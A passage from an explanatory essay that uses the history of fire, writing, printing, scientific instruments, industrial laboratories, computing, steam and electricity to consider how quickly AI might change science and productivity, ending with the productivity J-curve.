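A later date for cooking leaves the weak jaws and small teeth of *Homo erectus* unexplained. Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, concedes that no solution is satisfactory at present. The new date from Wonderwerk supports his argument, since it may put fire close to the origin of *Homo erectus*. But Marin-Monfort and colleagues found no evidence of cooking there, and they think that hominins took fire from wildfires when they could and let it burn out. Occasional fires in one cave are not enough to show that the whole species depended on fire.

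Other explanations for the small teeth do not involve fire. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* suggests that hominins could have softened their food by pounding, slicing or fermenting it, and describes cooking by early *Homo erectus* as unlikely.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, accept that hominins used fire early but think they used it to smoke meat and keep predators away from it. They calculate that a hippopotamus could feed a group of 25 for 22 days, if the meat lasted. Cooking would have added only about 1,200 calories for each hour of hunting, which they consider too little to justify the work of keeping a fire. Their hunting figure comes from eight records of recent hunters with bows and spears, and *Homo erectus* had no bows. They also estimate that keeping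 a fire took calories in the high hundreds per hour, so whether cooking was worthwhile depends on how many hours the fire burned for each hour of hunting. A group that kept a fire going to protect meat could also have cooked on it.

This dispute is mostly about dates. It is fairly well established that people now need cooked food, and this alone means that fire eventually had a huge effect. But the need could have arisen with *Homo erectus* or more than a million years later.

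Fire is therefore a poor guide to the speed of a modern technology. Its users were few and scattered, so a good technique could die out with the group that knew it. If cooking did reshape the body, the pace also depended on natural selection, for which 7,000 years is fast. AI's effects do not depend on biological change in its users.

### From accounts to astronomy

Writing is a closer comparison than fire, because its effects came through what people learned and recorded and did not require changes to their bodies. Baily and colleagues date its "initial impact" to between 3400 and 3200 BCE, when officials at Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq, began to press signs into clay tablets. Most of the tablets record goods, quantities and the people responsible, and most of the rest are word lists that scribes probably used for training.

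It took much longer for people in Mesopotamia, the region around Uruk, to use writing for literature or systematic observation. The table counts from 3300 BCE, and all dates are approximate.

| Use of writing | Date | Years after the first tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and word lists | 3400–3200 BCE | – |
| Hymns and collections of advice | 2600–2500 BCE | 750 |
| A series of observations of Venus, known from later copies | 1650 BCE | 1,650 |
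| Oldest surviving diary of regular sky observations | 652 BCE | 2,650 |

Part of the first delay came from the script. The earliest signs could record that an official had received so many sheep, but they left out most of the grammar of a sentence. Scribes took centuries to develop signs for sounds and word endings, so a hymn was beyond the system at first. (People surely sang hymns long before that. The table shows only when somebody wrote them down.)

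Besides writing, the sky records required time and an institution that would train and support observers for generations. Babylonian observers noted the positions of the moon and planets night after night, along with the weather, the level of the river and the price of barley, and their successors continued for about six centuries. The work took time because eclipses repeat in a cycle of about 18 years and Saturn takes 29 years to go round the sky, and no improvement in writing could have shortened those cycles. With enough records, Babylonian astronomers learned to predict eclipses and the movements of the planets. Ptolemy, working in Egypt in the second century CE, still used their report of an eclipse in 721 BCE.

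### Writing and sceptical inquiry

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt made the classic case that writing changed how people think. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), they argued that people without writing adjust their past to fit their present, usually without noticing. Their best example is the state of Gonja in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a tradition that its founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of the state's seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had five sons.

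Only the written version shows that the story had changed. Goody and Watt argued that once a society has many such records, readers can compare accounts and see that they conflict. They then have to ask which is true and how anyone could tell, and later readers can build on the answers. Goody and Watt thought this first happened on a large scale among the ancient Greeks, after they adopted an alphabet in about the eighth century BCE. A couple of dozen letters are much easier to learn than the hundreds of signs in Mesopotamian writing, so more people could read and criticise.

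Babylonian astronomy counts against the part of the argument about the alphabet, because the astronomers built up knowledge over centuries in a difficult script that few people could read. But it supports the more basic claim that lasting records make cumulative inquiry possible, since nobody could remember six centuries of planetary positions. Goody himself later gave more weight to lists and tables, including Mesopotamian ones.

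Another difficulty is that the Greeks had public debate as well as an alphabet. The historian Geoffrey Lloyd argued in 1979 that they learned to demand reasons and evidence largely through debate in their courts and assemblies. In 1968 the anthropologist Kathleen Gough compared Greece with India and China, which had also been literate for a very long time but had developed differently. She concluded that literacy makes such changes possible but does not cause them by itself. Goody largely accepted this, and wrote that he and Watt should have called their paper the "implications" of literacy instead of its "consequences". This weaker claim avoids technological determinism, the view that technologies drive social change by themselves, but it does not help predict how long a change will take.

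### The Vai study

Whether literacy changes thinking is hard to test, because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn much else. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave reasoning problems to villagers in Uzbekistan. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and asked what colour the bears are in a particular northern place. Villagers who could not read often declined to answer because they had never been there, while those with a little schooling usually drew the conclusion. The difference could have come from reading, from lessons or from the new collective farms where many of the schooled villagers worked.

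The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate these causes by studying the Vai people of Liberia (*The Psychology of Literacy*, 1981). The Vai have their own script, in which each sign stands for a syllable. People learned it from friends or relatives, without going to school, and used it mainly for letters and personal records. Other Vai learned Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and some learned English at government or mission schools. Just over a quarter of the men could read at least one of the three scripts.

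Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could not read with readers of these scripts, each learned in a different way. They tested several hundred adults on memory, sorting and logical reasoning, including problems like Luria's, and adjusted the results statistically for differences such as age and occupation. If literacy itself made thinking more abstract, readers of the Vai script should have done better on all the tests than people who could not read.

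Scribner and Cole concluded that people gain the particular skills they practise when they read and write, not a general improvement in reasoning. English schooling had the clearest effects, especially on how well people explained their answers, and it also helped with the logic problems. Literacy in the Vai script brought narrower advantages, which matched how people used it. Those who wrote letters in Vai were better at explaining a board game to somebody who had never seen it, and at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at remembering a list that grew by one word at a time, which resembled the way they had memorised verses.

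This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read transforms an individual's mind. People had chosen whether to learn the script, so the comparison was not an experiment, but that choice would tend to make readers look more able in general, and they did not. The study is weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose main claim was about what a society can do with an accumulated stock of texts. As Goody himself replied, the Vai had no large stock of texts in their own script to compare and criticise.

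The Vai created their script in about the 1830s, when they already knew of Arabic and European writing, and it could record whole sentences from the start. When the missionary Sigismund Koelle visited in 1849, he collected an autobiographical narrative written in it. The Vai got from their first signs to a narrative in about 20 years, compared with around 750 years from the first tablets to hymns in Mesopotamia, because they did not have to work out for themselves what writing could do.

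The long delay in Mesopotamia was therefore not a fixed property of writing, and it can't serve as a rule of thumb for AI. Scientists who take up AI already have laboratories, journals and universities, so they should be able to skip much of what the Mesopotamians had to invent. But the Vai script did not lead to a science of astronomy in its first 150 years, and even with a perfect script, an astronomer would still have had to wait 29 years to watch Saturn complete one orbit.

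## What printing, instruments and computers did to research

By the fifteenth century, Ptolemy's astronomy had been copied by hand for about 1,300 years, and any copyist could misread a number in its tables. Printing, which spread from Germany after 1450, gave scholars nearly identical copies. Like the microscope and the computer, it was a method of invention, because it made research itself more productive. These technologies are closer precedents for AI than fire or writing, because scholars were already doing organised research when they arrived.

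### Printing and trust

A hard-working copyist produced about two books a year, while an early printer usually made between 200 and 1,000 copies of a book at a time. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) that scholars who could buy many printed books no longer had to travel to compare them, and could more easily see where the books disagreed. For example, printers issued Ptolemy's world maps alongside medieval ones, which gave readers a reason to find out which were right.

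Matching copies also made mistakes easier to correct. Each manuscript had its own errors, so no single list of corrections could apply to every copy. A printer could publish one list, and readers in different countries could use it to correct the same line. Printing also preserved the corrected version, whereas manuscripts tended to get worse each time somebody copied them. In a later passage that A Working Library reproduces, Eisenstein described such fixity as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

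Early printers issued more old texts than new ones, including many on magic. A collection of supposedly ancient Egyptian wisdom went through fifteen editions before 1500. Some historians inferred that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Eisenstein replied that a larger supply of old texts may have helped scholars to form those theories. Copernicus, for instance, relied on a summary of Ptolemy that a Venetian press had issued in 1496. But nobody knows how much longer his work would have taken with manuscripts alone. Eisenstein conceded in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* that historians will probably never fully solve the problem of tracing such indirect effects.

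According to the historian Adrian Johns in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, early printed books were much less reliable than her argument suggests. Printers saw themselves as craftsmen who should interpret an author's words, so authors who wanted an accurate text had to supervise the printing. By about 1525, pirates were also producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers, and Johns writes that piracy made "any book difficult to trust".

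Scholars therefore had to build trust in other ways. The astronomer Tycho Brahe controlled the printing of his own observations and delivered the books by hand, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. Others formed groups that vouched for books, or started learned periodicals whose rules limited the power of printers and booksellers, Johns explains in a passage quoted in kfitz's *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*. One of the first such periodicals, the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, appeared in 1665, more than two centuries after Gutenberg set up his press.

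Stallybrass, who defends Eisenstein's main argument, writes that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited it. Johns argues convincingly that in the early years, being printed did not by itself make a book reliable. But much of Eisenstein's argument holds despite his examples, because nobody could have vouched for an edition while every copy was different.

### Cities with printing presses

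Economists had found no effect of printing in data on productivity or income per person, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, studied the growth of cities instead. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of about 1,800 European cities. These cities had grown no faster than similar cities without presses during the previous century, but they grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600. The comparison accounted for differences in size, location, universities and political status.

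Printers might have chosen cities that were about to flourish, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to address this problem. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. Distance from Mainz had no clear relation to growth before 1500, but afterwards the nearer cities grew faster. Dittmar found no such effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

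When Dittmar counted only the differences in press adoption that distance from Mainz could explain, presses appeared to add 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century. On this estimate, printing accounted for 68 percent of all city growth in the period, rather than the 18 percent he found with a simpler comparison. The 78-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost nothing to more than 200 points. Dittmar's evidence that printing helped cities grow is much better than his evidence for the size of the effect.

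Most of the benefit went to ports, and among other cities the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar attributes the difference to the hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping that presses issued, which were most useful to long-distance merchants. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, also found that cities where printers produced more material for business education tended to grow faster.

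None of this shows that printing helped science. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019), a preliminary paper, examines the payrolls of seven Italian universities. The median professor earned about the same as a skilled worker before printing and about twice as much afterwards. Professors of subjects such as anatomy and astronomy gained the most, and science made up a growing share of university courses. These changes began before the Reformation and before Europeans reached the Americas, so neither event can have started them.

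This evidence is weaker than the evidence on city growth, because university towns were going to get presses early anyway, and there is no good comparison group without presses. The revival of classical learning was also changing universities at the time. Dittmar answers that this revival had been raising the pay of professors who taught classical subjects, and that the trend turned towards science only after printing arrived. If he is right, printing affected science largely through universities, which Europeans had founded centuries earlier.

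### Why the telescope was faster than the microscope

In October 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a tube with lenses that made distant things look closer. Galileo heard about it the next year and built stronger versions. In January 1610 he saw small points of light near Jupiter that changed position from night to night, and he concluded that they were moons. He published the discovery in March, 17 months after the patent application. By the end of the year he had also seen that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system.

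Galileo was so quick partly because astronomers already had a theory they could use to interpret such observations. Copernicus had argued in 1543 that the planets go round the Sun, while the traditional view was that everything in the heavens goes round the Earth. Jupiter's moons contradicted the traditional view because they go round Jupiter. Anyone with a good telescope could check this on a few clear nights, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed it by early 1611. It also helped that spectacle-makers had been grinding lenses for about three centuries.

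Astronomers took a very long time to settle a related question with the same instrument. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but the shift is so small that astronomers needed far better telescopes and methods of measurement to detect it. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement in 1838, 230 years after Lipperhey's application.

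The microscope took about as long to transform medicine. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, described tiny living things in lake water in 1674 and had seen bacteria by 1676. Robert Hooke confirmed these observations the next year. But the German physician Robert Koch did not show that a particular bacterium causes anthrax, a disease of cattle and people, until 1876.

Leeuwenhoek could see microbes but not what they did. He found them in his own mouth when he was healthy. Many physicians blamed epidemics on bad air, and many naturalists thought that microbes arose by themselves in decaying matter, which would make them a result of disease rather than its cause. To show that a microbe causes a disease, researchers had to separate it from other microbes, grow it on its own and use it to make a healthy animal ill.

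That required methods that had little to do with magnification. In the early 1880s Koch grew bacteria on solid surfaces, where each kind formed its own colony, instead of in broth, where they mixed. He also used stains to make bacteria visible. The tuberculosis bacterium was almost impossible to see until he treated it with a synthetic dye from an industry that mainly served cloth-makers.

Poor instruments account for some of the delay. Most microscopes with several lenses gave blurred images with coloured edges until the 1820s and 1830s. Leeuwenhoek's single lenses were much clearer, but they were hard to make and he kept his best techniques secret. The historian David Wootton argued in *Bad Medicine* (2006) that the instruments had been good enough long before then and that doctors were not interested in what they showed. If he is right, medical ideas and habits caused even more of the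 delay.

Some of AI's results may be like the discovery of Jupiter's moons, which astronomers could check in a few nights and interpret with an existing theory. Others will be harder to interpret, as Leeuwenhoek's microbes were. If a model finds an unexpected pattern in patients' genes, for example, biologists will still have to work out whether the pattern causes a disease, and they may need new methods to do it.

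### Industrial laboratories

German synthetic dye companies were among the first businesses to run their own research laboratories, in the 1870s and 1880s. American companies were sceptical. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, a telephone company, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". American Bell's successor later founded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor.

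*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) traced how invention changed at American companies. The researchers digitised records of 1.6 million patents and linked the inventors to the census and the companies to surveys of industrial laboratories. The share of patents that went to teams had been flat or slightly falling for decades, then rose abruptly from the early 1920s. By the 1940s, engineers made up 0.7 percent of the workforce but produced a quarter of patents.

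The inventions changed too. Hartog and colleagues measured the share of patents that combined classes of technology no earlier patent had combined, using classifications made by outside contractors with no stake in the inventions. This share had been falling, but it rose quickly between 1920 and 1950. It averaged 5.4 percent from 1856 to 1945. The share was 3.3 percentage points higher for teams in companies with laboratories than for people who worked alone and were not engineers. It was no higher for teams outside companies than for those lone inventors.

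Inventors in the nineteenth century often worked with relatives, but putting two people on the same problem was evidently not enough. Laboratories brought together people with related skills, kept them working together, and made it easier to collaborate over long distances.

These comparisons do not prove that laboratories caused the new combinations, because companies may have opened laboratories in fields where there was more to discover. The advantage of teams shrinks by about a third when Hartog and colleagues account for differences between fields over time. A new combination may also be useless, although patents that another research group had classed as breakthroughs were 84 percent more likely to contain one.

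The delay of about 40 years after the German dye companies is hard to explain, because American companies had been growing larger, and workers better educated, since well before 1920. The First World War cut off supplies of German chemicals and made industrial research seem a national duty, but Hartog and colleagues take no firm position on the cause. A drawback of the new system was that women and immigrants took a much smaller part in it than in the old one.

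In a press release about its study, Harvard's Growth Lab (2026) suggests that AI tools for collaboration could play a similar role by making it easier to coordinate researchers. This idea can't be tested with the patent records, but there is some evidence from an early computer network.

### Bitnet

Bitnet, which started in 1981, let researchers at different universities exchange email and files. Universities joined in different years, so economists can compare those that had joined with those that had not. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) made this comparison using papers from seven leading engineering journals and found that joining increased collaboration between universities.

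Middle-ranked universities gained the most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. The effect was greatest for universities in the same area, although email would seem most useful to people far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that cheaper communication helped researchers to specialise in different parts of a project. Colleagues who could also meet in person may have found it easier to divide the work this way.

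More joint papers need not mean more discoveries. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) looked at patents instead. Inventors with links to a university patented substantially more after it joined Bitnet, and most of the increase came from teams that had not worked together before. The increase was limited to patents closely related to science, and company inventors without university links did not patent more. Both findings make it less likely that the increase simply reflected a general rise in patenting.

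### Better forecasts and dearer drugs

Computers have also taken over much of the calculation in science, and weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks working out a six-hour forecast by hand. It predicted an enormous change in air pressure on a day when the pressure was almost steady. In 1950, a team in the United States used an early electronic computer to make usable 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about a day to calculate.

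Forecasts have since improved steadily. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated that forecasts had gained about one day of range per decade, so a five-day forecast was as good as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier. They credit satellites and a better understanding of the atmosphere as well as faster computers. Forecasters also have the advantage of learning within days whether they were right.

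Drug companies wait years to find out whether a drug works. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, reports that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of companies' research and development spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The paper calls this trend Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline happened while many of the tools that chemists and biologists use improved enormously.

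| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Molecules that a chemist could make in a year | Perhaps 800 times more, during the 1980s and 1990s |
| Cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein | About 10 times lower since the mid-1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | More than a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Working hours needed to calculate a protein's structure from X-ray data | About 1,000 times fewer than in the 1960s (before AlphaFold) |
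| New drugs approved per billion dollars | About 80 times fewer since 1950 |

Some of the reasons for the decline have little to do with laboratory tools. Regulators demanded more evidence of safety after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. New drugs also have to compete with effective older ones, many of which are now cheap. Scannell and colleagues compare this to selling pop songs when every new song has to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.

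But they also think companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules. A molecule that sticks to the right protein in a dish often fails to help a patient. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients can be worth as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, not company records, but it explains how the tools could improve so much while the results got worse.

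Rising costs do not prove that the tools were useless, since the number of new drugs per billion dollars might have fallen even faster without them. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that this number had started to rise around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Part of the improvement comes from a shift towards rare diseases, for which companies can run smaller trials. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that developing a drug still cost large companies an average of about $2.2 billion in 2024, including the cost of failures.

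Cheap DNA sequencing does seem to have helped drug development eventually. It let researchers look for people whose genes already do what a proposed drug would do, and check whether the disease is less common among them. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval. Companies may well have studied such drugs more carefully, but the difference is large enough to suggest that sequencing has been most valuable for deciding what to test. The benefit took decades because researchers first had to collect genetic and medical records from hundreds of thousands of people.

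### Counting discoveries that used new tools

Histories that start from famous discoveries tend to miss such disappointments. According to AcademicJobs, Alexander Krauss examined more than 750 major discoveries, including all that won Nobel Prizes in science, and concluded that new tools and methods are the main cause of progress. In a related paper, *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), he found that a quarter of major discoveries since 1900 did not involve all three steps described in textbooks: observation, experiment and hypothesis testing. But every one of them required sophisticated methods or instruments.

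Krauss's definition is broad enough to include statistical methods as well as particle accelerators and X-ray equipment. Most unsuccessful research since 1900 has also used methods that fit this definition, so the figure of 100 percent is less impressive than it sounds. His data make a good case that modern science could not do without such tools, but they do not show how likely a new tool is to produce a discovery.

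Suppose that 90 out of 100 major discoveries each depended on a different new instrument. If scientists introduced 100 new instruments over the same period, 90 percent of them led to a major discovery. If they introduced 9,000, only 1 percent did. The list of discoveries is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, Krauss would need a list of new instruments that includes those that did not lead to a major discovery.

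Dittmar's study of cities and the two Bitnet studies partly avoid this problem, because they include cities without presses and universities that had not yet joined the network. But each study examines one famous or widespread technology, so they can't show how often new tools succeed in general either. A fair list would also have to cover a very long time. In 1800, two centuries after its invention, the microscope would have looked as if it had done almost nothing to explain infectious disease.

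## Steam and electricity: the delay between invention and effect

The microscope was an extreme case, but other important inventions also took decades to have much effect. Economists know the case of electricity best. American manufacturers began to use electric motors in the early 1880s, yet their productivity hardly benefited until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay around 1990, when many economists wondered why computers had spread so widely without making the economy much more productive. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he argued that the two technologies had followed a similar course, and that an observer in 1900 could have wondered the same thing about electricity.

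### From one big motor to many small ones

A typical factory in 1880 had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, and other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to reach the next storey. Owners had to place machines in rows along the shafts. The whole network turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and when a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used the reports of engineers and manufacturers to trace how electric motors replaced this system.

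At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts, and left the belts and rows of machines as they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor was driving 1,200 looms by 1895. The switch made sense for a mill that could get cheap power from a river some distance away.

In the 1890s, some owners adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could switch off one group while the others ran, and a breakdown stopped only part of the factory. Architects also had more freedom. In 1897 a Connecticut company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to supply with belts.

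Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so a saving of that size lowered total cost by at most about 0.75 percent.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners no longer needed shafts at all, so they could arrange machines in the order in which workers used them. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way. Roofs could be lighter, with windows in them, because they no longer had to hold up tons of metal. An engineering professor told a meeting in 1901 that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. (His examples came from companies that were pleased with their motors, so the average gain was probably smaller.)

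| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power capacity | Usual arrangement in electrified factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | One motor turning the old shafts |
| 1899 | Under 5% | Old shafts, with some group drive |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | Over 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | About 78% | Unit drive |

Nobody collected statistics on the arrangements in the last column, so Devine inferred them from technical journals and textbooks. The shares also slightly exaggerate the later progress, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. Each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Even so, more than half of factory power was electric by 1919, and productivity had barely responded.

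### Why owners waited

Factory owners often had good reason to delay switching to electricity. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine could save less than 1 percent of costs by buying motors alone. Getting the larger gains meant scrapping the building as well. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this problem. Companies building a new factory had nothing to scrap, and many chose unit drive. Some owners were also slow to understand electricity, and engineers were still arguing about the merits of group drive in 1926.

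Owners also depended on toolmakers, who had designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend.

Electricity was expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which small companies could rarely afford to do. Power companies then built large steam turbines and joined their networks, and by 1919 they supplied the power for 57 percent of capacity. David and Wright point out that power companies could build these regional networks partly because state governments had taken over their regulation from towns and cities.

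### The surge of the 1920s

American factories made 64 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s. Output per hour had also been growing slowly before 1914, so the First World War does not explain the difference.

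How much of this came from electricity is disputed. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a cause that affected almost all of manufacturing. Electricity fits, but so do other changes. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think this change and electrification reinforced each other.

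The economist Richard Langlois instead takes the breadth of the surge as a sign that America's willingness to let new businesses and methods destroy old ones explains the growth better than any particular technology does. *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reproduces the passage from his 2023 book.

Industries that installed more motors improved more, which is a better test of the two explanations than breadth, since both predict breadth. David and Wright estimate, in a figure Crafts also uses, that the spread of unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, half of the acceleration. The estimate may be too high, because industries that were building new factories for other reasons would have installed new motors in them anyway. Langlois's point also fits the rest of the story rather well, since unit drive spread largely through new factories,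 and a country that protected old ones would have waited longer.

### Steam

The delay with steam was about twice as long. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 British industry still got no more power from steam than from water. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, a figure that includes railways and steamships.

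The method behind these figures is called growth accounting, and it shows why a new technology nearly always starts with a small effect. Economists multiply the growth rate of the new equipment by the share of national income that its owners earn from it, and then add the savings from making the technology itself cheaper. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but steam engines earned only 0.4 percent of national income:

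3.9 percent × 0.004 = about 0.02 percentage points a year

Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew at the same rate. By then the engines' share of income was 2.2 percent, so the same calculation gives 0.09 points. The use of a technology can grow quickly for decades from a very small base before its effect is noticeable in the national figures.

Steam power took so long to spread mainly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds to supply one horsepower for an hour, so a mill beside a river had little reason to buy one. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's invention, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Engineers knew that engines running at higher pressure would use less coal, but these needed stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The coal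 needed for the same output then fell to about 5 pounds, and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth century.

Steam and electricity were therefore slow for different reasons. Steam had to improve before most people wanted it, and Devine notes that manufacturers who adopted it could keep the layout of their factories. Electric motors were good enough for most purposes by about 1900, but users had to change everything around them. AI is improving far faster than steam engines did, so the wait for the technology to improve should be much shorter, but that does not tell us much about how long users will take to reorganize around it.

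Crafts compared the two older technologies with computers and communications equipment. The table gives each technology's contribution to annual growth in percentage points.

| Technology | Country and period | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
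| Computers and communications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computers and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. On these figures, computers were by then already contributing more than steam ever had. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists had expected so much so soon. The comparison slightly overstates computers' contribution relative to steam's, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates the difference at a little under 0.2 points, too small to change the result for steam.

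His figures weaken the idea that every general-purpose technology brings decades of disappointment. Electricity's effect was still delayed, however, since most of its contribution in the 1920s came from the reorganisation of factories.

### How long technologies take to arrive

Steam and electricity are only two cases, and economists may have chosen them because their delays were so long. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. They measured the "adoption lag", the time between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a given country.

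Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average lag of 47 years between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a country. The version published in 2010 gives 45. Records of first adoption are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then more gradually, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. This acceleration ran through the whole two centuries they studied, so it began long before computers or modern globalisation.

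*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies, with some data up to 2023. The average lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The results imply that the typical lag has halved about every 60 years. If that trend continued, a technology invented in 2022 would take about eight years to reach a typical country.

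The shortest lags should be read with some caution. Fink and colleagues give 4G mobile networks, which date from 2009, an average lag of two years. Their data end in 2023, so no lag for 4G could exceed 14 years, and countries that a technology has not yet reached can't raise its average. 4G was also an upgrade to existing networks. Newer technologies do not spread quickly just because they are new. Solar power, which depends on a cell invented in 1954, took 56 years on average, largely because it was too expensive for most uses until recently.

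An adoption lag also measures only when a technology arrives, not how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two for 25 technologies. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues report that developing countries have caught up in their use of mobile networks. But their measure counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people without a phone, so it reflects access more than use.

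### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work takes time and money before it brings any benefit. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this can make productivity in official statistics appear to fall at first and later appear to rise more than it really has, in a curve shaped roughly like a J.

Suppose that a company has 100 workers who make 100 units of a product each year. For two years, 10 of them instead redesign the company's work around a new technology, and output falls to 90 units a year. Statisticians count 100 workers and 90 units, so they record a 10 percent fall in productivity. They don't count the new way of working as output because the company does not sell it, although the company gave up 20 units over the two years to develop it.

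In the fourth year, all 100 workers return to production and use the new methods to make 112 units. Statisticians record a 24 percent rise in productivity in a single year. This time they leave out an input, the redesign, which the workers use along with the company's machines. If using and maintaining the redesign costs the equivalent of 4 units a year, productivity is really about 8 percent higher than at the start.

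| Year | Units made | Measured productivity | Productivity if the redesign is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 112 | 112 | 108 |

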